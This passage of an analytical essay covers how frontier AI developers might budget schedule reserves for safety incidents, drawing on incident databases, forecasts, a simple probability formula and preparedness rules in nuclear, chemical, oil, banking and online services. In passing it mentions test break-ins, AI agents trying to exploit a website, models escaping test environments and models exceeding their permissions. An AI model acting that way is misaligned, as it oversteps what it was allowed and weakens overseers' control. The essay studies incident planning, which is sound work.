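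Incidents can also overlap. At Anthropic, the test break-ins came to light in July, while the private discussions about cryptography were under way or about to begin. Cathedral's report arrived in October, and the accelerated migration will last into 2027. All of this fell at least partly on people who work on security. A reserve large enough for one incident might have been used up by autumn.

There is too little evidence about what these responses displaced to show that developers keep no reserve. OpenAI's research clearly suffered. Anthropic kept its public dates through the summer but hasn't explained how it found the time.

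### Incidents that stay out of the news

This sample isn't representative. Anthropic appears in nearly every case, probably in part because it publishes more than most developers about what goes wrong. A company that investigates less, or doesn't publish its findings, would look safer in a list like this.

Small incidents are missing too, which makes developers look less prepared than they are. When an on-call engineer fixes a problem overnight and no project slips, a company has little reason to announce it. Anthropic assigned codes to 37 groups in its September 2026 report on misuse, and most of those cases attracted far less attention than the spying campaign of the year before. In some of them, a reserve may have worked as intended.

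Secrecy can hide serious incidents as well. The cryptography findings stayed out of the news for months. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and has kept much of this scrutiny from the public, so the order against Fable 5 may be less unusual than it looks. Other incidents are unknown even to the developer responsible. Anthropic would probably still not know about its three test break-ins if OpenAI hadn't disclosed its own.

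## How likely an incident is within the life of a plan

To budget for incidents, a planner needs to estimate the chance that at least one will happen before the plan ends, which for a safety roadmap usually means within the next year or two. Neither Anthropic's roadmap nor OpenAI's outline of its response plan includes such an estimate. The totals in public databases of AI incidents are a poor guide to what will happen at one company.

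### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the press, of harm and near harm from AI systems. In mid-November 2026 its newest entry was Incident 1828. The numbering gives a rough idea of how quickly entries are added. Editors assigned 101 numbers from August to October 2025 (Atherton 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*), 108 in the following three months (Atherton, February 2026 roundup), and 148 from May to July 2026 (Atherton, August 2026 roundup). The next 210 took about three and a half months.

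The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a much larger list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. On 12 November 2026, it contained about 18,935 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet.

Most of these events have little to do with a frontier developer's schedule. TechRound reports that 179 of the 346 incidents the AI Incident Database logged for 2025 involved deepfakes. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the same database, only 2% of reported incidents happened before deployment. The database therefore contains almost no failed evaluations or accidents during testing. One exception is Incident 1828, in which a safety-testing firm's AI agents tried to exploit a research organisation's website.

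The totals also depend on where editors look. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Many new entries describe old events, and the editors keep revising the counts for past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes.

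The OECD uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The incident and hazard categories are broad enough to include Microsoft's lobbying over data-centre parts and a forecast of job losses in Germany. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the list probably covers only a subset of all incidents, and that the system is likely to misclassify an article as a separate event if it appears more than four days after the original story. On 10 November, for example, the monitor listed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident, though the plan was a response to the OpenAI breach in June.

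Even in a perfect press archive, a rising count of incidents can mean that AI has become more dangerous each time someone uses it, that more people are using it, or that journalists are paying more attention. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how badly these explanations get confused, using self-driving cars in California. Companies testing the cars there must report collisions to the state within ten days, which gives a fairly reliable record to compare with press coverage.

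The two records barely matched. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database had between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Allowing for slow reporting raised it only to 0.199. A planner who used the press to judge whether collisions were becoming more common would have done little better than guessing.

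The likelihood of an incident also depends on how much people use a system. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis by the AI insurer AIUC, estimates that incidents involving frontier AI roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. On these figures, incidents per unit of use fell by more than 80%. AIUC has a commercial interest in the subject, and the size of the fall depends on which datasets are included, but the rate still falls if any one of them is left out.

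That is good news for a customer deciding whether to use a model, but less comforting for the developer's safety team, because every serious incident interrupts its work, however many uneventful conversations there were in between. The planner needs the number of incidents per developer per year, which the public databases don't provide.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts avoid some of these problems because people can ask about the exact event they care about. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median answer of 62% from AI experts and 70% from superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The public's answer was 35%.

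Both expert groups thought that, if such an event ever happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031 and an even chance it would happen by 2035. Multiplying that one-in-four chance by the experts' probability that the event happens at all gives about 16% by 2031. Spread evenly over the years until then, that is very roughly 5% for an 18-month plan.

That 5% covers the whole world. Forecasters most often expected these events to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Many would start outside frontier developers. But an incident can ruin a developer's plans for the year without killing anyone.

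The same survey also asked a question more relevant to planners. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Such a restriction would be a serious incident for the developer. The American order against Claude Fable 5 came two days after the survey closed, but it wasn't a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released the model. If VandeHei is right that the administration has blocked other models, the experts may have expected restrictions to come later than they did.

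Other forecasts are more alarming, partly because of their wording. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, assuming that companies and governments continued their existing practices but added no new protections. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more.

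The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "catastrophic" broadly, for example as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. The initiative also reports average answers, which a few very worried experts can pull up, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. Even so, the gap between the two studies is large enough that a planner shouldn't put much weight on either figure alone.

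A third estimate, with a lower threshold, comes from a prediction market. In Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, people bet on whether AI's actions will directly cause $1 billion in damage, counting each death as $10 million. In late 2025, they put the chance at 25% by the end of 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027. This is weak evidence because the market was small and used play money. It mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the threshold.

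### From a count to a chance

A planner can get a more useful estimate from a simple count. The unit is the developer-year, meaning one developer operating for one year. If there were *k* incidents in *n* developer-years, the chance of at least one in the next *t* developer-years is:

1 − (n / (n + t))^(k + 0.5)

The formula assumes that incidents arrive at random, at a steady rate. If that rate is λ, the chance of getting through *t* developer-years without an incident is e^(−λt). Since nobody knows the rate exactly, the planner averages this expression over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that better fit the record.

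The averaging needs a prior, which is a starting view of which rates are plausible. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice when a planner knows little beforehand. Its density is proportional to 1/√λ, and in practice it adds half an incident to the count. This matters most when the count is zero, because dividing incidents by years would then give a rate of zero, and the planner would conclude that an incident was impossible.

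In an invented example, six developers over three years give 18 developer-years. An 18-month plan adds 1.5 developer-years for a single company, or nine for all six. If the record contains three incidents, the chance that one company has no incident during its plan is (18/19.5)^3.5, or 0.756. The chance of at least one is therefore about 24%.

| Invented count of past incidents | Chance for one developer in 18 months | Chance that at least one of the six has an incident |
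|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 18% |
| 1 | 11% | 46% |
| 2 | 18% | 64% |
| 3 | 24% | 76% |

The last column shows how an incident can be fairly unlikely at any one company and still be one the industry should expect. A regulator that oversees all six companies would be unwise to plan for 18 months without an incident, even though five or six of them might well get through that period without one.

Three incidents are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 90% range for the single developer's chance runs from about 9% to 44%. The 24% figure is reasonable to plan with, but it is only a rough estimate.

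The counts are invented because there is no complete public record of incidents at the six large developers. Anthropic and OpenAI alone had more than three serious incidents in 2026, so the true chance of an incident of any size at those two companies is surely higher than 24%. Incidents that take up two months of a safety team's work are rarer, and outsiders can't count them from what companies disclose.

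A developer could do better with its own records, as long as it decides beforehand what to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no settled rule for when one incident ends and another begins, or for whether a repeated failure counts once or several times. In the invented example, counting two related break-ins as one incident lowers *k* from three to two and the chance from 24% to 18%.

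Internal records can miss incidents too, for example when they include only automatic alerts. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### What the chance does to a schedule

Suppose an incident delays the safety team by eight weeks and has a 24% chance of happening during the plan. Imagine 100 such plans, ordered from the shortest delay to the longest. The first 76 have no delay and the last 24 are eight weeks late. The median delay is zero and the average is about two weeks. The 80th plan is eight weeks late, so a plan meant to hold in 80% of cases has to allow for the full eight weeks.

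| Basis for the schedule | Weeks in reserve | Chance that the reserve is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The median, or likeliest, course | 0 | 76% |
| The average delay | 2 | 76% |
| An 80% chance of finishing on time | 8 | 96% |

The last figure is 96% because the same formula leaves about a 4% chance of two or more incidents.

A manager who asks a team for its most realistic schedule will probably get the first row. The team is right that the most likely course is for nothing to go wrong, but its plan leaves out an event with a one-in-four chance, and nobody reading the schedule can see that. The two-week reserve in the second row doesn't save any deadlines, though it looks more prudent. The eight-week reserve does, but it takes up about a tenth of an 18-month plan.

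At an 80% target, a small disagreement about which past incidents to count can remove the entire eight-week reserve. If the planner counts two instead of three, the chance of an incident falls to 18%, and the plan no longer needs a reserve. At a 90% target, the plan needs the eight weeks whether the record contains one, two or three incidents. A planner should try several counts and targets before deciding that a reserve is unnecessary.

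Teams also underestimate the risk if they consider each kind of incident separately. Suppose a misuse event, an accident and a failed evaluation each have an independent 24% chance of happening during the plan. A team could reasonably call each one unlikely and leave all three out. But the chance that at least one happens is 56%, so an incident is more likely than a smooth schedule.

### Learning from comparable projects

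Another way to set a reserve is to take an outside view, which means looking at how long similar projects took. Planners usually take an inside view, in which they list the steps of their own project and estimate each one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky did much of the research behind the outside view, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned it into a practical method called reference class forecasting.

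The planner first chooses a reference class of comparable past projects and collects their overruns. The planner then decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and raises the estimate accordingly. *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, a case study of an Australian road authority, describes this increase as a contingency, added as a percentage of the base estimate.

Suppose eight of ten comparable projects ran no more than 30% over their original schedules. A planner who wants an 80% chance of finishing on time would add 30% to a 12-month estimate and promise the work in a little under 16 months. The planner doesn't need to know what will go wrong, because the old overruns already include the effects of illness, bad estimates and emergencies. Adding the full eight weeks from the incident calculation as well would therefore count some of the same delay twice.

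The British government adopted the method in 2004 as the standard way to correct cost estimates for transport projects. Its *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* later added far more data. Flyvbjerg's early examples include the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail railway. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association, which recommends using the method alongside traditional ones and considers it especially helpful for non-routine projects.

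The evidence that reference class forecasting is accurate is weaker than its wide use might suggest. The Australian study said there was little empirical evidence on how accurate the method was or how it compared with others. *Reference class forecasting*, a more recent review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, says that questions remain about its validity and where it applies. The case for using it rests heavily on the well-documented tendency of large projects to overrun. If plans usually promise too much, even a crude correction based on real outcomes should help on average.

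A safety roadmap doesn't have an obvious reference class. Anthropic's five earlier goals are the closest match, but they are too few. A developer could add its internal security projects, which it knows much more about than outsiders do. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) describes the method as relying on past projects similar to the one at hand. Roads and railways would be a poor choice, but past migrations to new security systems might be a good one.

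### When the past is a poor guide

One objection to using past incident rates is that frontier models change too quickly for those rates to be a good guide. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk standards were written for narrower systems and that rapid change has left little stable scientific consensus. A model that can break into well-protected networks isn't comparable to a chatbot from three years earlier.

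Suppose the rate of incidents in the invented example doubles every year, as AIUC estimates for its broader set of incidents. The three past years then get weights of 1, 2 and 4, which gives six developers a total of 42 weighted developer-years. The next year has a weight of 8, and half of the year after adds another 8, so one developer's 18-month plan has a weight of 16. With *n* = 42, *t* = 16 and the same three incidents, the chance rises from 24% to 68%. If better safeguards halve the rate every year instead, the chance falls to 5%.

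That is a wide range, and past counts alone can't settle which trend is right. But the objection doesn't justify a plan without a reserve. Planners should reserve more time than the old rate implies if they believe models are becoming more dangerous, and can reserve less if they expect safeguards to outweigh that danger, but they should be able to say which safeguards and why. They can also repeat the calculation every few months and give recent incidents more weight.

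Incidents aren't independent. Developers use similar methods and some of the same outside software, so one flaw can affect several of them. One company's disclosure can prompt others to look for incidents of their own, as OpenAI's disclosure did at Anthropic. An incident can also make the next one less likely. After an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, Uber suspended its self-driving operations and the rest of the industry became more cautious, according to Abraham and colleagues. They found that reported incidents returned to their usual level within six to 12 months of such crises.

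If incidents tend to hit several developers at once, the chance that at least one of the six is hit falls below the first table's 76%, because more of the incidents happen in the same months. The chance for a single developer can stay at 24%. But the outside investigators a developer was counting on may already be working for a competitor, which makes having its own staff more valuable.

Uneven losses are a bigger problem for the schedule. The example assumed that every incident delays a plan by eight weeks, but real losses are probably heavy-tailed, meaning a few incidents do far more damage than the rest. Suppose nine in ten incidents delay a plan by four weeks and the tenth delays it by a year. The average delay across all plans is still about two weeks, and a four-week reserve now meets the 80% target, but about one plan in 40 slips by a year.

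Spare weeks are the right protection against ordinary incidents, but adding a year to every plan to cover the rare incident that takes that long would not be sensible. For that case, a developer is better off deciding in advance which goals it would abandon and which older model it could fall back on.

Finally, some catastrophes have never happened, so they have no base rate and the formula is useless for them. With no incidents in 18 developer-years, it gives a 4% chance over the next 18 months for any event, whether a flood at the head office or an accident that kills a million people. The estimate comes only from the prior and the length of the record.

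Expert judgment is the main alternative, and it is also unreliable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that, by 2030, there will be an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median answer was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Such estimates can help a developer decide whether to build or release a model, but not how many weeks to add to a roadmap, because deadlines would no longer matter to a developer that caused such a disaster.

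Planners could use near misses to roughly estimate the rate of a disaster that has never happened. They would estimate how often a model gets out of its test environment, then multiply that by the chance that the remaining safeguards would fail to stop it from doing severe harm. The second estimate would still depend heavily on judgment, but the first could come from records. Sidhu and colleagues report that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

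## How other industries plan for failure

For decades, some industries have set aside resources for possible accidents. Five of their systems are useful comparisons for AI safety plans, and in four of them the rules came after a disaster.

| Industry | What led to the rules | What companies must have ready | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Emergency plans and trained responders | Two federal agencies |
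| US chemical plants | Gas leak at Bhopal, India, 1984 | A worst-case analysis, an accident history and arrangements for responding | The Environmental Protection Agency and local committees |
| US offshore oil | Exxon Valdez tanker spill, 1989 | A spill plan, with equipment and crews under contract | The Interior Department |
| Large banks | Trading scandals and the financial crisis of 2007–09 | Capital, and a plan for the bank's own collapse | Central banks and other supervisors |
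| Google's online services | Arguments between developers and operators | A fixed allowance for failure | Automatic monitoring |

### Nuclear power

In 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident had no identifiable effects on health, but it showed that federal, state and local governments needed to plan and communicate better, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Power Plants*. The commission won't license a reactor without reasonable assurance that the public could be protected in an emergency.

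Emergency planners define two zones around each nuclear plant. The first reaches about ten miles, where people might breathe in radioactive material, and the second about 50 miles, where it might contaminate food and water. Planners also grade emergencies on four levels, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency". In a general emergency, officials would normally evacuate everyone within two miles and people up to five miles downwind, and tell most others in the ten-mile zone to go indoors. Officials can depart from this default, but it saves them from having to devise a response in the first hour.

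Each operator must rehearse its plan with local authorities at least once every two years. The NRC inspects the exercise, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates it. Before an April 2026 exercise at the Peach Bottom plant, FEMA said it would send its evaluation to the NRC within 90 days for use in licensing decisions, according to SMNewsNet's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania* (2026). The NRC publishes each plant's performance and can shut down a reactor if it loses confidence that the public is protected.

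A weak emergency plan can cost a nuclear operator its whole investment. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost billions of dollars and never entered commercial service, largely because the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation they thought couldn't work. US nuclear operators must also carry about $500 million of insurance for each site. If damages from an accident exceeded that amount, all of them would have to contribute to a shared fund of more than $15 billion.

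The American system has never had to respond to the kind of accident it was designed for. The NRC reports no radiation injuries among the public since commercial plants began operating, so the evidence that the plans work comes mostly from exercises. In March 2011, the NRC advised Americans in Japan to stay 50 miles away from the damaged Fukushima Daiichi plant, five times the distance covered by evacuation plans in the United States. That advice is a reason to doubt that the American evacuation zone is large enough.

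An earthquake and a tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012, an independent inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made. The regulator and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami that rose above the level of the site could knock out all its electricity, but neither had made sure the plant could withstand one.

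The inquiry found that people in the industry and the government had come to believe that a severe accident wouldn't happen in Japan. This belief gave them a reason not to prepare. If regulators ordered new protections, opponents could ask, even in court, why the same regulators had called the old ones safe. Regulators also resisted stricter international standards for emergency planning because they feared alarming residents.

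Japan's national nuclear drills didn't include a severe accident or a simultaneous natural disaster. When both happened, workers read by flashlight from an emergency manual with missing sections. The government's local response centre had no filters to keep out radioactive material, and its staff had to abandon it. Only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the government ordered the first evacuation. By the end of the month, at least 60 patients from nearby hospitals and nursing homes had died from complications of being moved.

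Both countries held drills, so drills alone can't make a plant ready. Japan's regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it had little reason to choose a scenario that would embarrass the industry. The American arrangement has two agencies, public results and a licence at stake, but it may change. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes a September proposal to loosen licensing and oversight rules for both existing and new plants. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* calls the wider effort a "wholesale rule rewrite".

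### Chemical plants

In 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. In 1990 the U.S. Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules on chemical accidents, and the EPA issued them in 1996. The rules apply to about 11,500 sites that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances.

eCFR's *§ 68.12 General requirements*, as in force in July 2026, requires every operator to analyse its worst-case release, compile a five-year accident history and coordinate with local responders. Operators of more dangerous processes also need an emergency response programme with exercises. Operators send all this to the EPA in a single plan.

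EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) explains that the public can see the worst-case analysis only in a federal reading room, unless the company releases it voluntarily. In the reading room, people can look up ten sites a year of their choice, as well as those that threaten the area where they live or work. Access is restricted because a terrorist could use the analysis to choose a target.

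Local committees are supposed to turn the companies' information into community emergency plans. In a 2023 survey, states reported 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or whose status was unknown. Without an active committee, a company can file a good plan that nobody nearby is ready to carry out.

A company can also plan for the wrong disaster. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. The owner had filed a plan for a leak of ammonia gas. The explosion came from ammonium nitrate, a solid fertiliser that wasn't on the EPA's list of chemicals that require a plan.

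The overall record has improved. The EPA counts 147 accidents in 2014 and 81 in 2023, a fall from about 12 to 7 per 1,000 registered sites. The remaining accidents are still serious. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, published by Earthjustice, an environmental group that campaigns for stricter rules, counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at these sites since 2004.

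It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rules. New Jersey, for example, requires companies to consider safer designs, but the industries concerned had at most two accidents a year there. The EPA judged in 2022 that these numbers were too small to support meaningful conclusions about the policy's effects. AI regulators will have the same trouble if serious incidents stay rare.

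EPA has tightened or loosened its chemical accident rules with each change of president. According to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency added requirements in 2017, withdrew or changed some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to cut them back again.

Under the EPA's proposal, existing refineries and chemical plants would no longer have to study safer designs. The 2024 rule requires an outside audit after a single accident. The EPA would either abolish compulsory outside audits or require them only after two accidents in five years. It expects the changes to save about $240 million a year and says it lacks data showing that the 2024 additions prevent accidents.

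In its August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year. In late September, Earthjustice still described the changes as a proposal. The changes mainly target the 2024 additions, so operators would still have to analyse a worst case and report their accidents. The EPA is also delaying a separate requirement for response plans, the subject of GAO's *Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plans*, a government review published in November.

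### Offshore oil and fantasy documents

When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the companies that were supposed to respond had far too little equipment ready. The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed the following year, requires offshore operators to plan for their worst possible spill and to have the people and equipment for it under contract. In 2010 the Minerals Management Service both approved these plans and collected the government's income from drilling, which gave it a reason to keep the drilling going.

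BP's oil spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico, nearly 600 pages long, covered a leak of up to 250,000 barrels a day and listed equipment that could supposedly recover about 490,000. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people, and BP's well began to leak. The flow peaked at about 62,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the plan's worst case. The government estimated that skimming boats recovered about 3% of the oil.

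In January 2011, a national commission appointed by President Obama described how little anyone had checked BP's oil spill response plan. The plan named as its wildlife expert a man who had died several years before BP filed it, and it listed walruses, which don't live in the Gulf, among the animals to protect. Other oil companies had very similar plans, some of which also listed walruses.

The more serious problem was that nobody had a proven way to close a leaking well 1,500 metres down. In May, engineers lowered a steel dome over the leak, but ice-like crystals of gas and water clogged it. They needed 87 days to stop the flow. The Coast Guard had led a large national exercise a month before the explosion, but the scenario was a tanker accident off New England.

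In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke called plans like BP's "fantasy documents", meaning plans that reassure people more than they prepare anyone to act. Clarke argued that a plan is likely to work when the organisation has handled similar events often enough to learn from them. Planners who lack that experience draw on experience of something that looks similar. American officials, for instance, compared evacuating cities before a nuclear war with evacuating them before a hurricane. The comparison makes the plan convincing and helps the organisation carry on with the dangerous activity. Clarke didn't think the planners were usually lying, since many believed in their plans.

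Calling a plan a fantasy after it has failed can be unfair, because any failed plan looks like one. Clarke's idea is more useful beforehand, for asking what experience a plan is based on. BP could have cited smaller spills and leaks in shallower water, but not a blowout at that depth.

The BP case also suggests that adding detail may not be enough to fix AI developers' response plans, which have been criticized as too vague. BP gave plenty of figures, but they misled people because nobody had tested them.

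After the Deepwater Horizon spill, several oil companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps equipment for capping deepwater wells ready on the Gulf coast. Operators now have to show that they have access to such equipment before they drill in deep water. Competitors share the cost of this technical fallback.

### Banks

A bank's capital is the money from shareholders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors require banks to hold some of it for operational losses, such as those from fraud, lawsuits and broken systems. They added this requirement partly because of cases such as Barings, a British bank that collapsed in 1995 after one trader ran up hidden losses of more than £800 million.

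The international rules, which a committee in Basel writes, link the reserve to a bank's own record. The starting charge, *B*, depends on the bank's size and income. The rules then multiply it by:

ln(e − 1 + (*L*/*B*)^0.8)

Here *L* is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. Suppose *B* is €300 million and the average loss is €20 million. *L* is then also €300 million, so the multiplier is 1 and the bank must hold €300 million. If its average loss doubles to €40 million, the multiplier rises to 1.24 and the bank must hold about €372 million. A bank with larger past losses must therefore hold more capital, but the requirement rises more slowly than the losses. The rules let national regulators ignore past losses, and the EU and Britain have chosen to do so.

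Since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has run stress tests on large banks. It models a hypothetical severe recession, estimates how much capital each bank would lose, and sets the size of the bank's capital buffer to match. A bank can use the buffer in bad times, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses until it rebuilds the buffer. These limits give managers a reason not to use it casually.

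Large banks must also write resolution plans, which explain how the authorities could close them down without using public money or causing panic. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected the plans of five large American banks as not credible and gave the banks less than six months to correct them.

Silicon Valley Bank had been spared much of this planning when it failed in March 2023. Regulators had loosened the rules for banks of its size, and its first Federal Reserve stress test wasn't due until 2024. It had filed its first resolution plan only three months earlier. Customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next.

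A test might not have helped, because rising interest rates had damaged the bank and the Federal Reserve's scenario the year before assumed they would fall. Later that month Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready for Credit Suisse, but they arranged a takeover by UBS instead because they thought using the plan could spread the panic.

Capital has a better record than resolution plans. The largest American banks entered the pandemic in 2020 with far more capital than they had held in 2007, and none of them failed. Enormous government support for the economy also helped, so it's hard to tell how much of this was due to capital. But capital is useful even if nobody predicted the crisis, and it is available on the first day.

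### Online services

Google's developers wanted to release new features quickly, while the engineers who kept its services running wanted fewer changes, because changes cause most outages. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes the compromise. Managers choose a target for a service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The other 0.1% is the error budget, which leaves room for failures caused by risky releases, experiments or bad luck. Once failures use up the budget, new releases stop.

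A sample policy in Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) measures failure over the previous four weeks, or 40,320 minutes. With a 99.9% target and steady traffic, the budget is about 40 minutes of complete failure.

Suppose that on day 3 a bad release makes a quarter of requests fail for 80 minutes. That equals 20 minutes of complete failure, or half the budget. The policy requires a written review of any incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, so the team has to write one.

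On day 15 the whole service fails for 25 minutes. This brings the total to 45 minutes, which is over budget, so the team has to halt all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes. Normal releases resume 16 days later, on day 31, when the first incident drops out of the four-week period and the total falls to 25 minutes.

The result depends heavily on the target. At 99.99%, the budget would be four minutes, and the first incident would have used five times that. At 99%, it would be almost seven hours, and neither incident would have delayed anything.

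Managers agree to the rule before they know which product it will delay, and a monitoring system does the counting, so there is less to argue about when the rule takes effect. People can still dispute the result, and the sample policy sends those disputes to the chief technology officer.

Google also limits routine operational work, including incident response, to half of its reliability engineers' time, and when the load exceeds that, developers have to take on some of it. Other teams had started to assume that one internal system, called Chubby, would never fail. In quarters when it had failed too little, Google deliberately took it down, in effect running a drill for every team that depended on it.

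None of this prevents every large outage. On 12 June 2025 a faulty update disrupted much of Google's cloud services worldwide. Developers had released the code without the usual control for turning it on gradually. According to Google's incident report, engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty part in most places within 40 minutes, though one large region took almost three hours. Google then froze changes to the affected system until it had repaired the weakness.

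### Waymo's retreat to city streets

Waymo, which makes driverless taxis, withdrew from freeways in November 2026. This is a recent example of a partial fallback at an AI company, although Waymo isn't a frontier developer.

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It kept testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

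When Waymo paused its US freeway rides, its city rides continued. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), so customers in the other eight lost no service. Because Waymo had started on city streets and added freeways later, it could easily fall back to city rides without building anything.

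Recovery has gone less well. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that the company had already halted freeway rides once in 2026. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that cars kept entering construction zones after an earlier restriction and the company's fixes for similar incidents in May. This time the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that its corrections work. A fallback gives engineers time to fix a problem, but someone still has to check the fix before the service returns.

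### What frontier developers could borrow

Outside grading is probably the most valuable feature. NVIDIA has promised regular drills and Z.ai says it has held one, but no outsider has published a grade for either company. Without access to a model's weights, a grader could check whether a developer can reach the right official on a Saturday or move its customers to an older model within 12 hours. Developers could invite an outside grader before any law requires it.

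Shared severity levels for AI incidents would also help. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) compares AI with nuclear safety, pandemics and cybersecurity, where organisations have agreed in advance on who must notify whom. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so countries don't have to agree on terms during a crisis. Without published severity levels, a government that receives a warning from OpenAI can't easily tell how serious it is.

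Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of scenarios, and that developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators file their responses to each. They would say what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they had committed. The authority could then spot two companies relying on the same outside help. Clarke's warning applies too, because the filed responses could become fantasy documents unless somebody tested them.

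If AI developers reported a five-year accident history, as the chemical industry does, outsiders would have the counts they now lack for estimating how often incidents happen. The reading rooms for chemical companies' plans are a compromise between publishing the plans and keeping them secret. They are inconvenient, and the EPA calls them an inefficient way to get information that Congress never restricted. But a similar arrangement for the most sensitive parts of an AI response plan would be better than asking the public to trust the company.

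Google's stopping rule would need more care, because an error budget assumes that some failure is acceptable, and no number of mass-casualty attacks is. The rule would make more sense for smaller failures that can lead to serious ones, such as hours of monitoring downtime or cases where a model exceeded its permissions without doing harm. A developer that used up its allowance would hold new releases while the team fixed the cause. This would free time for repairs without adding weeks to every plan.

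A reserve like the banks' buffer could address Anthropic's concern that public deadlines need to keep up the pressure. A safety team could hold back some staff time, and managers who used it would have to postpone something commercially valuable until they restored it. Teams would then be unlikely to treat the reserve as ordinary spare time.

Experience in the oil and chemical industries also suggests preparing the fallback early. BP's engineers had to work out how to close the well while it was leaking. The EPA has long thought that companies can best study safer alternatives while designing a new process, when changes are cheaper. For an AI developer, the cheapest time to make sure customers can move back to an older model is before those customers build products that work only with the new one.

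### Where the comparison fails

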